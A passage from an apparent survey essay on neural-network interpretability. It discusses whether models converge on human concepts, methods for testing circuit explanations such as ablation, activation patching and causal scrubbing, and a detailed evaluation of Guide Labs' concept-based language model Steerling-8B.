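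Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer followed the trend in which higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge went with greater similarity to vision models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. This is a good answer to the claim that the trend has ended, but it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail, because Herbst and colleagues again compared 1,024 items at a time.

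### Similar effects, and similar ignorance

Neighbour scores compare what models store, but two models could store similar things and use them differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) directly compared how models use what they store. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions were arranged similarly across 23 language models from five families. The similarity score was 0.78, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled.

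They then fitted a rotation between pairs of models on some words and tested it on others. In one test, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model that had processed only text, rotated it into a model that answers questions about images, and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs. The second model reported an elephant in that half. This worked 92 per cent of the time across 24 pairs of objects and four source models.

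The image model had learned from pictures paired with text, which may explain much of this. When Murphy and Brostow used image classifiers that had never processed text, the transferred directions had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, and two-thirds of that effect was shared across related classes. Some vision models trained without labels showed no such match.

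Language models also learn from overlapping collections of human writing, so their similarity may reflect that shared text more than the world. Scientific models are a better test. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, most of which process atomic coordinates, chemical formulas written as strings, or proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representation resembled that of the best model.

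But on molecules unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models collapsed onto similar representations that held little information. Models can evidently resemble one another because they all fail to capture the same information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structure does not establish that models represent the same reality, since part of the similarity may be spurious. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

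Despite these doubts, the evidence that models converge on broad categories is strong, but we can infer much less from it about whether people could read the result. Rotating a model's activations leaves every item's neighbours unchanged, so two networks could score a perfect 1 without either having any readable neurons. Murphy and Brostow also began with English words, so their method could not have found a concept that has no English word.

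### The case for alien concepts

Huh and colleagues themselves give reasons why models might not converge on human concepts. A system built for one narrow task, such as predicting protein structure, may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of the world. They also note that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, so today's models may look more human than capable systems have to be. Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals with different senses. A tick senses differences in heat and a bat senses echoes, so one may be unable to perceive what is obvious to the other.

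Models can also reach the same answers in different ways. Claude's two-path method of addition, for example, gives the same result as carrying the 1. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 papers that found models can behave compatibly even when their internal representations do not match. So a readable model that performs as well as an unreadable one may not show how the unreadable one works.

Gao and colleagues raise a different possibility, that capable models "perform complex tasks in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". This could be true even if every concept involved were familiar. A model might judge whether a reviewer liked a film by adding up ten thousand faint cues in the wording. People could understand each cue, but only the full list would describe the model's method accurately, and any summary would get some reviews wrong. Olah's comparison with the Linux kernel allows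 for a long description, but it does not help if the description keeps growing with the model's ability until nobody can use it, even with help.

The same researchers also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which small, readable models and large, ordinary ones share recurring circuit patterns. People could then learn the patterns in the small models and look for them in the large ones. As preliminary evidence, they report that both kinds of model make bad predictions on mostly the same tokens, though this may only show that some text is hard to predict.

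### Observations that would separate the accounts

The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about systems that already outperform people. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, experts should be able to learn such a system's features and use them without its help, much as they learn a new scientific term. If Olah is right, this should get harder the further the system is ahead of people. Chess grandmasters have learned concepts from AlphaZero, so people can learn at least some knowledge beyond the human level. Researchers would need to test randomly chosen features to find out how much, because choosing the teachable ones favours a positive result.

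Another test would use a series of models that are increasingly strong in one subject. Researchers would use named concepts to write the best account they could of each model, then measure how much of the model's performance the account fails to reproduce. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that this shortfall stays small. Olah's curve predicts that it shrinks until the models reach human level and then grows. If Gao and colleagues' worry is justified, researchers could keep the shortfall small only by making the account longer and longer, so they would also have to record its length.

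Comparing models could also help test the natural abstraction hypothesis, if the models took different kinds of input, such as images and text, and shared little training data, and if researchers checked fine distinctions as well as broad categories. The hypothesis predicts that the models will match closely wherever both kinds of data contain the relevant information. Koepke and colleagues' results count against it to the extent that their longest captions contained what the images showed, which is hard to establish for any caption.

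## Setting tests for readability before building

People can find a plausible explanation of how nearly any network works, so those who want to build a readable model should decide beforehand what the explanation has to get right. If they choose the test afterwards, they can keep changing the prompts, the parts and the measure until something scores well. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in June 2026 with the company's language model Steerling-8B, gives an unusually explicit list of requirements.

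Guide Labs defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description of that variable for people. It gives five conditions for trusting an account built from such concepts. Suppose the ministry's wheat predictor has a variable labelled "warm nights after flowering" and, according to the account, this variable lowers one field's predicted yield by 0.40 tonnes per hectare.

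| Condition | What it requires | Test on the wheat predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variable is part of the computation that produces the output | Check that the yield prediction uses this variable, not a copy that analysts fitted later |
| Agreement | The account predicts the effect of a change to within a tolerance ξ | Set the variable to zero and see whether the prediction rises by 0.40 |
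| Validity | The change puts the model in a state that its training covered | Blank out an entry, as training often did, instead of entering an impossible temperature |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes what the variable holds | Check on new fields that the variable follows warm nights and nothing else |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the builder reports the rest | Compare their contributions with the unexplained remainder |

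Nativeness, agreement and validity make up what Guide Labs calls causal faithfulness, which means that the variable behaves as the account describes. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means that the label describes what the variable holds and the variables carry enough of the prediction to matter. An account can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. Guide Labs' example is a variable labelled "sports" that also holds hidden information about gender. The account correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label is incomplete. Similarly, if the wheat variable also rose with cheap seed, the ministry would blame warm nights for damage caused by the seed.

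The formula for agreement is

|observed change in output − change the account predicts| ≤ ξ

Some designs satisfy this exactly. If the output is a sum of concept contributions and a remainder, removing a concept changes the sum by that concept's contribution, and ξ can be zero. But this follows from arithmetic and does not explain how the network determined that the concept was present. Guide Labs says its guarantee covers particular questions about an output, not every neuron.

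For coverage, Guide Labs uses

coverage = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

K is the contribution of the named concepts, U is the contribution of the "unknown" concepts, which the model learned without labels, and R is the remainder. If K is 3, U is 6 and R is 1, coverage is 90 per cent because it counts both K and U, but the named concepts supply only 30 per cent. A builder who cares about readability should therefore set a separate minimum for K.

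### Information that is present but unused

Finding a concept with a probe is the weakest evidence that a model uses it. If the wheat records include each farm's region, a small classifier can probably recover the region from the activations, whether or not the yield prediction depends on it. Guide Labs cites studies in which probes did well even on randomised word representations, and others in which they found features that the model encoded but never used. Probes are still an easy way to choose where to look, but researchers have to change something inside the model to find out what it uses.

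### Keeping a circuit, then removing it

A circuit is a small set of connected parts that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. They can test this by ablation, which means replacing a part's activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they ablate everything outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the result as

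score = (output with only the circuit − output with everything ablated) / (full model's output − output with everything ablated)

"Output" here could be the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The ideal sufficiency score is 1. To test whether the circuit is necessary, researchers ablate it and keep the rest of the model, and the same formula should then give 0. The literature often calls the sufficiency score "faithfulness", although it only shows that the circuit's outputs match the full model's, not that both reach them in the same way.

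A circuit can do well on a test of sufficiency and badly on a test of necessity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) searched for circuits behind 16 predictions in simple stories. When each circuit had 20 neurons, 14 scored at least 0.95 for sufficiency, but removing the circuit cut the predicted word's probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some words, the model evidently had other pathways to the same answer. The sufficiency score can exceed 1, because the rest of the model may, on balance, suppress the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

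Some researchers also compare circuits with random sets of connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit scored higher than all 100. This shows that the choice of connections matters, but it is an easy test for a circuit that a search procedure selected for its score.

The result also depends on how researchers ablate. In a much-studied task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* notes that the original test of the circuit proposed for this task ablated the attention heads outside the circuit but kept all the connections between the heads inside it, including some that were not part of the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several kinds of ablation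 because the choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

### Three parts that cancel

A circuit can pass both tests perfectly and still leave out most of the mechanism. Suppose three parts contribute +5, −5 and +1 to an output, and ablation sets a part's contribution to zero.

| Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A (+5), B (−5) and C (+1) | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 6 |
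| B and C | −4 |

Keeping only C leaves the answer unchanged, so C scores 1 for sufficiency. Removing only C takes the output to 0, so C looks necessary too. A and B influence the output most, but their contributions of 5 and −5 cancel on this input. A might promote any name that appeared earlier in the text, while B suppresses names that have just been repeated. On a sentence where B stays inactive, an analyst who had concluded that C is the whole mechanism would predict an output of 1, but the model's output would be 6.

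The last two rows of the table expose the error, because they remove A and B separately. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network's weight matrices into simpler pieces, builds this into its definition of importance. A piece is unimportant only if the output stays the same however much of it researchers ablate, alone or with any selection of the other unimportant pieces. Each piece has an importance g between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the piece by

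mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If the analyst gives A and B an importance of 0 and C an importance of 1, the output becomes 5r₁ − 5r₂ + 1, which can fall anywhere from −4 to 6. Its average is still 1, so the analyst has to measure the error on each draw and not the average output. The typical error is about 2.

Random draws work less well when the cancellation involves many parts. If a hundred small parts supplied the +5 and another hundred the −5, the typical error would fall to about 0.2. An adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging selection, could still remove one side and produce an error of 5. The search needs limits, because an adversary that can tailor its selection to each input may exploit noise to make even a correct account fail. One remedy is to require the same selection for a whole batch of inputs.

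If A and B always rise and fall together, one can reasonably object that a test separating them puts the model in a state it never enters, which violates Guide Labs' validity condition. Even then, the account should say that A and B form a cancelling pair, because leaving both out hides the fact that the answer depends on their balance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the stricter standard in training by ablating pieces of the weight matrices separately at each position in the text and penalising the decomposition if the output changes.

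### Patching activations between prompts

Ablating a part removes everything it contributes, including information unrelated to the question. Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Louvre is in" and saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one part's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so neither can cause the shift.

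The direction of the patch affects what researchers find. They can insert a good activation into a failing run to see what restores the answer, or a bad one into a successful run to see what breaks it. If the answer needs two parts together, breaking either one has an effect, but restoring only one does not. The reverse is true if either part is enough. Real models contain such backups. When researchers ablate certain heads in GPT-2 small that carry the right name, others take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so an important head can look less than a third as important as it is.

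Patching also misses whatever the two prompts have in common. Gao and colleagues gave their sparse models a task that involves tracking whether a variable in a program holds text or a set. Each pair of prompts used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. Good scores were easier to get with patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfactory, so patching is not simply a stricter version of ablation.

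Another limitation concerns combinations of parts. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a part A that feeds a part B, so that B's value is normally b = ma + c. The output might contain the term

(a − a₀) × (b − ma − c)

where a₀ is A's original value. If researchers patch A, B recomputes and the second bracket is zero. If they patch B, A keeps its original value and the first bracket is zero. The term could be very large, and patching one part at a time would never reveal it. With five parts in this idealised setting, such patching misses 71.4 per cent of the dimensions in the space of possible cubic formulas.

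In Kadu and colleagues' tests on real models, patching one part alone always revealed at least some of the interaction. But in 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible when they patched both parts together. They then directly tested two connected heads in the GPT-2 circuit for names. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent. The pair also passed a repeat test on new prompts, with the criteria fixed in advance. The single measurements seem reliable for this pair, but the team treats the result as exploratory.

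### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an entire explanation at once. Researchers first draw a diagram of the steps they think the model takes and match each step to a part of the model. Suppose they claim that part A checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part C is irrelevant. For an input starting with 5, they may replace A's activation with its value on an input starting with 8, because both numbers are above 3, which is all A is supposed to check. They may replace C's activation with its value on any input. They make as many of these replacements as the explanation allows in one run and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

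Replacing a part's activations with its activations from other inputs keeps them within their normal range. This breaks only the link between the part and the current input, which should not matter if the part is irrelevant.

Redwood Research tested a small model that judges whether brackets balance. Two pairs of claims about how it works recovered 88 and 84 per cent of its performance, but all three claims together recovered 72 per cent. Redwood also studied how another small model continues a repeated pattern, predicting B after "A B ... A". The standard explanation recovered only 35 per cent, and a much more detailed one recovered 86 per cent. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not fully pass Redwood's test either.

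A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a part detects. An explanation that leaves out parts that suppress an answer can also score too well, as the account consisting only of C did. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the result most.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that he wished the group had never tried to produce faithful explanations. He believes nobody has produced a very faithful one for a model beyond toy size, and recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. His view is a strong argument against seeking complete explanations of large models, but a much weaker one against trying to read out a single hypothesis about wheat.

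### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation is more credible if it correctly predicts behaviour that played no part in finding it. Gao and colleagues worked out how one of their sparse models chooses between one and two brackets to close a list in Python code. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. The full, unablated model did fail on long nested lists, and its failures followed the strength of the signal. They also made it wrongly close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand.

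These predictions are better evidence than a good score on the original prompts because they could easily have turned out wrong. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Those models may use the same method, or several methods may fail on long lists, so a correct prediction about behaviour does not by itself identify the mechanism. The team had also picked circuits that seemed simple for close study.

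### Scoring the labels

None of these interventions shows whether a label is right. To check the labels in its concept library, which a language model had written, Guide Labs collected the words most typical of the passages assigned to each concept. It ranked them by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

so a word that is twenty times as common in those passages as elsewhere has a lift of 20. Nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts, named each concept themselves and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They judged that 55 per cent of the time they did, and that 17 per cent of the time the words were incoherent or noisy.

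Eight people then rated possible labels for 34 concepts from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. The language model's labels averaged 3.98, and those written by other people averaged 3.50. Labels borrowed from concepts with similar names averaged 2.72, and those from neighbouring subjects 2.08, so the raters did not approve every plausible phrase.

This is good evidence that the labels fit the passages. But Guide Labs wrote the labels before training Steerling-8B, so the study could not show that the model's variables match their labels. To test this, the company gives a language model the label, its description and the words that the variable makes most likely, and asks it to rate how well they match from 1 to 5. This is easy to repeat across many concepts, but it only tests the variable's effect on the output. A "sports" variable that also responds to gender could promote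 "coach" and "goal" and still be rated 5. A stricter test would use the label to predict when the variable activates on new text, including pairs of sentences that differ only in the suspected extra information, such as gender.

### Why a small circuit is a poor target

Short explanations are easier to read, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging circuits by how much performance they recover for their size. This measure is useful for describing circuits but risky as a target for an automatic search, because the search can reduce the size by deleting large parts that cancel, and it will select C alone over the true mechanism. A replication of Gao and colleagues' work found circuits that were small and looked sensible but did not work as the full model did. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a system to find circuits by rewarding good scores, likewise warns that a high-scoring circuit may be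 an artefact of the reward. It checks whether each circuit contains parts that people had already identified, whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether a random circuit of equal size fails.

A circuit's size also depends on what researchers count as one part. Some studies count an attention head as one part, while others count it as dozens of separate channels. Even a circuit of five neurons is hard to read if superposition makes each neuron respond to several things. Gao and colleagues themselves call size only a proxy for interpretability.

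A builder can still use size to choose between circuits that pass the other tests. The builder needs to fix the tolerance, the kinds of ablation and the prompts before the search begins, and should keep some of the adversarial ablations and new inputs out of the search. Otherwise the search will optimize circuits to pass those tests as well.

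## Routing predictions through named concepts

Instead of looking for concepts in a finished model, a builder can choose them before training and make the model use them. Koh and colleagues introduced this design, the concept bottleneck model, for classifiers in 2020. A bird classifier of this kind would first estimate a list of properties that people have chosen, such as a hooked beak or a red wing, and would then work out the species from that list alone:

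input → concepts → label

In the original version, as Guide Labs describes it, the second step is linear, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the properties. People can read this sum and correct it. If the model has mistaken a shadow for a red wing, someone can set that property to zero and see which species the model then predicts.

The design needs concept labels for every training example and a list of concepts that covers everything the answer depends on. In 2024 Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and other researchers extended it to generative models, adding a channel of unlabelled concepts to carry whatever the list missed. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (CB-LLMs; Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, ICLR 2025) applied bottlenecks to language models. ChatGPT supplied the concepts, which suited particular tasks, such as sorting news stories into world, sport, business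 and technology. Guide Labs considers such lists far too narrow for a general language model, which also has to learn from code and mathematical proofs.

Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights and a list of more than 33,000 concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random during training, and it works on blocks of 64 tokens at a time. Guide Labs chose this type partly because the model learns to handle missing tokens, so researchers can use a hidden token as the baseline when they measure how much a word in the prompt affected the output.

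### Labelling 11 billion pieces of text

Guide Labs built its list of concepts with a pipeline called Atlas. The company sampled 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million chunks, which were about 150 tokens long for ordinary text. A language model then tagged each chunk's subject, purpose and tone in its own words, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Atlas grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. It discarded about 17,000 clusters that a language model had judged incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, 38 per cent of which concern science and mathematics.

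To label the rest of the text cheaply, Guide Labs trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and ran it over the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. The smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from, were less accurate than those that came directly from the tags. A language model rated how well each label applied to its chunk on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The smaller model's labels averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for those from the tags.

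In the human study described earlier, raters preferred Atlas's names for concepts to names that other people had written. The advantage was only 0.22 points out of 5 for concepts whose typical words people had found confusing, and more than 0.5 points for the rest. Guide Labs takes this difference as a sign that the language model was naming real patterns, since a model that invented plausible names could do so equally well for a jumble of words. But the comparison covered only about one concept in a thousand, and the raters never saw the passages the words came from.

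### Splitting the final vector

Steerling-8B's transformer has 32 layers. After the last one, each position holds a vector h of 4,096 numbers, from which an ordinary model would compute its logits directly. Steerling-8B first splits h into three vectors:

h = k + u + r

The vector k comes from the named concepts, which Guide Labs calls "known". A small network uses h to give each named concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that stay fixed after training, and k is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's activation. The vector u is a similar sum over 101,196 unlabeled "unknown" concepts that the model develops during training. The residual r is what remains of h after subtracting k and u.

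A token's logit is the dot product of h and the token's stored vector W, so it splits in the same way:

logit = k·W + u·W + r·W

The named part splits further into one term for each concept. Suppose the model is filling in a hidden word in an article about savings, and "bonds" has a logit of 5.0.

| Part of the model | Activation | Direction · W | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
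| "Risk" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "Public debt" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All unlabelled concepts | | | 1.4 |
| Residual | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

The named concepts contribute 3.1 in total. Setting "investing" to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit to 3.2, the value calculated from the table. This satisfies Guide Labs' condition of agreement with no error.

However, the sum would be exact even if the concepts had random directions, because r is defined as the remainder, so exactness does not show that the directions match the concepts. For the same reason, k, u and r always add up to the original h, so the split does not change the output unless someone edits or removes one of them. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) diagrams the model's mathematical operations and classifies it as a residual model. This design is looser than a bottleneck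 in Koh's sense, where the answer depends only on the concepts.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier, stricter version in which the sum had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through named or unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs on models with about 1.5 billion weights in the transformer, and kept the residual. The model without it predicted text worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, that model levelled off at about 31 per cent, while the version with a residual reached 36. Guessing scores 25, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half the model's advantage over chance.

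### What the losses reward

Guide Labs relies on training to make a variable labelled "investing" respond to investing, because this arithmetic does not ensure it. The company trains the model to reduce the sum of four losses. The first, which is usual for a language model of this type, penalises wrong guesses at hidden tokens.

The concept loss compares activations with the Atlas labels. A label indicates only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss first combines the concept's activations a₁, a₂ and so on across all the chunk's tokens:

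P(concept occurs in chunk) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)...

If "investing" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on three tokens, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. When the chunk has the label "investing", the penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45, and training pushes the activations up. A single strong activation is enough to make the penalty small, but so are 150 activations of 0.02, which combine to 0.95 even though no token in the chunk shows the concept clearly.

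The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to supply what the labels leave out. It works out what k would be if every activation matched its label, subtracts that from h, and penalises the distance between u and the result:

reconstruction loss = |u − (h − k according to the labels)|²

If u matches perfectly and the named activations are correct, the residual is zero. The loss therefore shrinks the residual by moving its contents into the unlabelled concepts, but this alone does not make those contents easier to read.

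The independence loss discourages the two kinds of concept from carrying the same information. It penalises the squared covariance between each number in k and each number in u, measured over a batch of tokens. Covariance only detects linear relationships. If a number in k takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a number in u is always its square, their covariance is zero, although the first completely determines the second. Guide Labs chose a linear measure because the parts combine linearly in the logit.

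### How much of the output comes from named concepts

Guide Labs uses "concept contribution" to measure how much predictions depend on concepts. Its formula is the one given for coverage in the previous section. In the example above, concept contribution is (3.1 + 1.4) / 5.0 = 0.90, although the named concepts supply only 3.1 / 5.0 = 0.62.

Steerling-8B scores 0.876 on text it was not trained on. Guide Labs' June report doesn't divide this figure between named and unlabelled concepts, so the named share, which is the part people can read, could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.876. The company has released the model's weights, so outside researchers could calculate the split.

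The unlabelled share is likely to be large. There are three times as many unlabelled concepts as named ones, and the finished model can use up to 128 unlabelled concepts for each token, compared with 32 named ones. The reconstruction loss also trains the unlabelled concepts to capture whatever the labels miss. In one published example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The five highest-scoring concepts behind part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", but also "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address".

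The last two look much like concepts that the model developed without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists several of these, including one for the word "you" in six languages, one that separates spelled-out numbers from digits, and others for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. People can evidently interpret at least some unlabelled concepts, but only after training, as with an ordinary model. The bottleneck therefore saves them less work than its score suggests.

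Another weakness of concept contribution is that it measures support for one token at a time. Softmax probabilities depend on differences between logits, and two words on the same subject may get nearly the same support from the named concepts. If the main alternative to "bonds" is "shares", the named concepts may have little effect on which of the two the model predicts.

| Token | Named concepts | Unlabelled concepts | Residual | Logit |
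|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bonds" | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| "shares" | 3.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 | 2.9 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The model gives "bonds" about eight times the probability of "shares". The residual, which the notes to the released code call a "small correction term", accounts for nearly all of the difference, even though the concept contribution for "bonds" is 0.90. Even a small term can determine which of two close alternatives is more likely.

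The best evidence that this isn't happening all the time comes from Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the model's weights. The company removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmark tasks. Guide Labs also found that training a model with no residual at all did harm. The two results are compatible because Steerling-8B had a residual for most of its training but lost it at random some of the time, so it learned to work without one. The test left the unlabelled concepts in place, and removing them as well would show what the named concepts can do alone.

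### Concept leakage

The names may be inaccurate even if the named share is large. In concept leakage, a variable carries information beyond what its label describes, as in the earlier "sports" example. A label only marks a concept as present or absent, but an activation can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can make the model use the extra precision to encode anything that improves prediction.

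Suppose the hidden word in a match report is either "won" or "lost", and the model has a concept labelled "English football". Each unit of this concept's activation raises the score of "lost" relative to "won" by 10. The rest of the model puts "won" ahead by 8.

| Activation of "English football" | Its support for "lost" | Support for "won" from the rest | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | "won" |
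| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | "lost" |

The model could learn to set the activation to 0.7 when the surrounding text suggests a victory and 0.9 when it suggests a defeat. Both values indicate football, and both bring the concept loss close to zero over a chunk with many such tokens. Someone examining the second case would see that "English football" contributed 9 towards "lost" and might conclude that the article's subject explains the word, even though the activation also encodes the result of the match.

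Koh and colleagues prevented this by feeding the correct labels into the second step throughout training. If that step receives a 1 whenever the text is about football, it cannot learn to distinguish 0.7 from 0.9. The drawback is that the second step is never trained on the model's own imperfect estimates. Guide Labs compromised by using the correct labels all the time at first, then only half the time.

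In a trial on smaller models, the company instead reduced the share of inputs supplied by the labels to zero. The models did just as well on language tasks, but their concepts matched their labels poorly. The average rating on the previous section's label-matching test stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the labels supplied half the inputs. A model's concepts can apparently lose much of their meaning without its performance declining.

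The finished Steerling-8B scores 3.77 on this test, where 3 means a concept's words partly fit its label and 4 means they mostly do. That is reasonable for a list of this size, but good scores on this test, concept contribution and independence do not rule out leakage. Researchers could test for leakage directly by training a probe to predict the result from the football activation alone.

### Performance and scale

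Steerling-8B averages 51.6 per cent over seven benchmarks. Guide Labs compared it with six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and puts it within about 10 per cent of their average. The gap varies a lot between models, and OLMo 2, which used about four times the computation, scored 67.3. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 and an early DeepSeek model, but would trail both without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after Guide Labs gave it extra training that included much more mathematics. Differences in data therefore affect the comparison at least as much as the concepts do. All six of the other models are far weaker than today's leading models.

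To isolate the cost of the concepts, Guide Labs trained four families of smaller models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. It varied the size of the models at several fixed budgets of computation C, found the lowest loss for each budget, and fitted a curve of the form

lowest loss = constant × C^α

For next-token models, the exponent α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them. A more negative exponent means loss falls faster as computation grows, so these fits give no sign that the penalty from adding concepts grows with scale. Guide Labs concludes that the concepts impose a "small, fixed scaling offset".

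Guide Labs also explains why the slopes may overstate how well its design scales. The list of concepts is the same length in every model, so the concept module accounts for about 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest models. These models perform worse than their size would suggest, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The computing budgets for the models with concepts also covered only about a thirtyfold range, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of them. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61, but the model reached 2.72, which means that it gives the correct token roughly 10 per cent less probability than predicted. That is a fairly small error for such a long extrapolation. Guide Labs did not train a version of Steerling-8B without concepts, so it could only estimate how much they reduce performance at full size.

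All four of Guide Labs' interpretability measures (concept loss, independence, concept contribution and the match with labels) improved as computation increased, although the fitted curves explained only 50 to 73 per cent of the variation. The company infers that models of this kind become easier to understand as they grow. But the rise in concept contribution might come entirely from unlabelled concepts, and Ismail and colleagues found no change in how reliably models of different sizes detected the labelled ones.

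### Entangled concepts and weak steering

Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. The independence loss stayed close to zero for about two-thirds of the run, then rose to about 2.7. The named and unlabelled concepts had begun to carry overlapping information, which makes it partly arbitrary how much credit each gets for the output. Guide Labs attributes this to two training schedules that reached difficult settings at about the same time. One was hiding most of the tokens in each passage, and the other was making the model rely increasingly on its own concept activations instead of the labels. This explanation is plausible but rests on timing. Trials on smaller models had shown no sign of the problem.

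A late checkpoint also responded poorly to steering, which means changing the model's output by changing its concepts. To steer towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the model's vectors in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The company tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model give the resulting text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The company then took the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

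| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoint, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Late checkpoint, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Late checkpoint, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

On the late checkpoint, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than describing them in the prompt did, but it produced much worse text. Steering was particularly unreliable for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly Guide Labs added their direction. The company's explanation is that the model had not learned to respond to vectors altered in this way, because none appeared in training.

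Guide Labs then continued training for another 150 billion tokens, a stage called mid-training. It again hid a varying share of the tokens, and gradually stopped substituting labels for the model's own activations. It removed the residual 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, and penalised overlap between the residual and the named concepts. It also limited each token to 160 concepts, 32 named and 128 unlabelled, to keep explanations to a manageable length.

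Guide Labs added four short phases of steering practice. It injected a concept's direction at tokens where the concept belonged, then rewarded the model for activating the concept and for giving more probability to words typical of it. In a separate trial, the company repeated one mid-training run with and without this practice. Ordinary mid-training raised the concept score from 1.07 to 1.21, and the practice added only 0.04 more. The practice mainly improved text quality, which rose from 0.99 to 1.14.

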